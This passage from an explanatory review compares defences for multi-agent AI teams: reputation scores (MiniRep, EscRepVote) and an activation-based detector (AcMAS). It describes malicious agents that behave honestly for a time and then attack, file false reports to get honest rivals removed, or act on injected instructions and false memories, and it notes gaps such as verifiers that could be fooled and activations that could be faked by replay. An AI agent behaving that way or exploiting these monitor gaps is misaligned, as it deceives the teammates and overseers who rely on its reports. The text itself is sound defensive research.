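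| Method | Mathematics, clean | Mathematics, attacked | Programming, clean | Programming, attacked | Emotions, clean | Emotions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 59.3% | 43.8% | 79.5% | 51.8% | 18.5% | 10.7% |
| Moving average | 54.8% | 53.9% | 77.5% | 74.7% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| Beta score | 55.3% | 54.4% | 76.8% | 73.9% | 21.5% | 19.6% |
| EigenTrust | 56.0% | 42.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
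| TrueSkill | 51.8% | 48.6% | 77.5% | 71.0% | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| MiniRep | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 21.2% |

TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, ranks the agents after each task. MiniRep has the highest accuracy under attack in all three subjects. Its lead is largest in mathematics, but there it was already 7.5 points ahead of every other method before any attack. The attacks then lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 0.9 for the beta score. So in mathematics, MiniRep's advantage seems to come more from picking better answers than from resisting attackers.

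MiniRep's lead also depends on some of the agents using strong models. With seven strong agents and three weak ones, its accuracy in mathematics under attack was 76.6%, compared with 65.8% for the beta score. When all the agents used weaker models, both methods had an accuracy of about 36%.

EigenTrust's poor result in mathematics is probably weak evidence against the method. EigenTrust normally combines the agents' ratings of each other, but here every agent held the same ratings, taken from the verifier. It also replaces negative balances with zero, so if no agent's average quality exceeds one half, every agent gets the same weight. This appears to have happened, since malicious answers got into the final group of seven in 94.8% of attacks under EigenTrust and in 95.2% when the group was random.

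The more serious problem is that it is unclear how much of MiniRep's success comes from reputation. The older scores used the verifier's assessments only after each task, to update their records, while MiniRep also used them before combining the answers. A method with no memory that applied the same verifier to the current answers might have done nearly as well, but the experiments don't include one. Zhang and colleagues say that they compare complete procedures, not individual parts.

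MiniRep's detector also identifies attackers poorly. In mathematics, it flagged about 35% of malicious answers and 9% of the others. In programming, the rates were about 10% and 5%. The system can flag at most three of the ten agents, and every test had exactly three attackers, but a real team wouldn't know where to set that limit.

### Attackers that build a record

Designers worry most about malicious agents that behave honestly at first, and two of the seven attacks test this case. In both, the malicious agents behave honestly for 30 tasks. In the on-off attack, they then attack on every task. In the adaptive attack, only some of them attack at a time, chosen based on MiniRep's current scores.

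Zhang and colleagues give detailed results for programming teams with seven strong and three weak agents. When the on-off attackers used strong models, equal votes fell from 83% to 45% and TrueSkill from 77% to 51%. The beta score fell only from 79% to 75%, and MiniRep rose from 79% to 81%. Across both attacks and all four choices of malicious agents, MiniRep beat the best older method in five of eight cases, tied in two and lost in one. It won by one to three points, a difference of one to three tasks out of 100.

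These attackers responded to reputation but didn't try to deceive the verifier. Zhang and colleagues left out attacks by someone with access to the screening models, which they trained on examples of five of the seven attacks. The other two attacks change a single operation or boundary value in an otherwise honest answer. In mathematics, MiniRep did about as well against these two as against the other five, with 61% and 62%, which is some evidence that the verifier generalises. This result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker could try out wordings until one passed, as in the persuasive agent example above.

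The tests also left out the debate. Every method used the same stored first answers, so no malicious agent could persuade an honest one to abandon a correct answer.

### Reporters with a reputation

A team that can't check everything its members do may ask them to report misconduct and check only the reports. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* studies what happens when malicious agents can report too. In its three simulations, agents compete to advertise products, attract users to a chatbot, or catch fish from a shared lake. Half the agents are malicious. Some are prompted to win at all costs or to misuse the reports, and others were fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

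The system was easy to abuse when every report led to the removal of the agent it named. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, the bad agents with further training filed false reports against their competitors, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents with further training mostly reported truthfully, probably because removing a greedy rival leaves more fish. An agent can therefore report honestly and still behave badly, so its reputation as a reporter shouldn't count as evidence that it behaves well.

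The paper's RepVote scheme gives each reporter the beta score described earlier, which starts at 2/3 and depends on how many of its reports were valid. When an agent reports a peer, the reporter's score adds to a running total of suspicion against that peer. Once the total reaches 2/3, a verifier examines the peer's recent actions, removes the peer if it has broken a rule, and updates the score of each agent that contributed to the total. The total then returns to zero.

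An agent with five false reports and no valid ones has a score of 0.25, so three reports from agents with that score are needed to trigger a check. This protects honest agents and reduces the verifier's work.

RepVote is weak because an agent can offset false reports with valid ones. An agent that has made ten of each still has a score of 0.52. The revised version, EscRepVote, uses the escalating penalty described earlier, multiplied by a factor $k$. With $k = 3$, the same agent's score is 0.07. A false report only reduces the weight of the agent's later reports and never removes the agent.

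The study compares these schemes with two simpler ones. "Checked" verifies every report, and "Backfire" also removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects. The table shows how well each scheme separated bad agents from good ones. Each score is the area under the detection curve divided by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is chance level and scores can exceed 1.

| Scheme | Advertising, further training | Advertising, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, further training | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishing, further training | Fishing, told to abuse reports |
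|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

Backfire works extremely well against agents that lie constantly, because each lie is a chance to remove them. But it also removes honest agents that make mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than chance. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings in the full study. In eight settings it used less of the verifier's time than Checked, by up to 37%, but in the worst case it used 71% more.

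A designer who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect would probably choose EscRepVote. But each run lasted only 15 rounds, too short to show how much escalation harms honest agents that make occasional mistakes.

The verifier in these schemes is a very small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and every score depends on its verdicts. The bad agents exploited the reports, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't model attackers that try to fool the verifier. They analysed the mixing of valid and false reports mathematically but didn't train agents to do it. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, decided which agents had really broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents, so the measure of success also has a noticeable error.

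### Looking inside the model

A defender with access to a model's internals can look for malicious agents without judging their answers. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. *When Agents Go Rogue* describes AcMAS, a detector that compares an agent's activations with those from normal work.

AcMAS first records the final-layer activations from a set of harmless runs and averages them to get a prototype, $\mu$. For each new response with activations $h$, it calculates

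$$\delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu),$$

and flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds 0.12. In geometric terms, the two lists of numbers then point in directions more than about 28° apart. Around 50 harmless runs are enough for a good prototype, and the calculation adds only 0.2% to the time the model needs to respond.

The paper tests AcMAS on agents that an attacker has misled with disguised instructions, false tool results or false memories. It reports the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. A perfect detector scores 1. AcMAS averaged 0.94 when the agents worked in synchronised rounds and 0.93 when they didn't. G-Safeguard, which analyses the messages between agents as a network, scored 0.69 to 0.74 in synchronised teams and 0.41 to 0.46 in unsynchronised ones. AcMAS's F1 score stayed above 0.9 with up to half the agents compromised.

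AcMAS had a false-alarm rate between 4% and 7%. It checks every response, so even at this rate false flags would soon add up. A reputation score that collected the flags over time would help, though the paper doesn't use one.

AcMAS pushes a flagged agent's activations back towards the prototype and has the agent write its response again, instead of blocking it. This matters in teams where every member has its own job. On questions that needed five specialised agents, removing suspects with G-Safeguard cut the share of tasks the team finished from 96% to 68%, while correcting them with AcMAS kept it at 96%. These figures count all finished tasks, whether or not the answer was right.

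AcMAS doesn't need a verifier to check answers, but it must learn from harmless runs, and the researchers leave open how to handle attackers that gradually shift their activations. The larger obstacle in an open team is getting access to activations. If robot 5's language model runs on another company's computers, robot 1 receives only its messages. Robot 5 could send its activations too, but a malicious operator could just as easily send a recording from an honest run. The method therefore suits an organisation that runs all the models itself and worries about outsiders misleading them. Peers that don't control each other's models still have to judge them by what they write and do.
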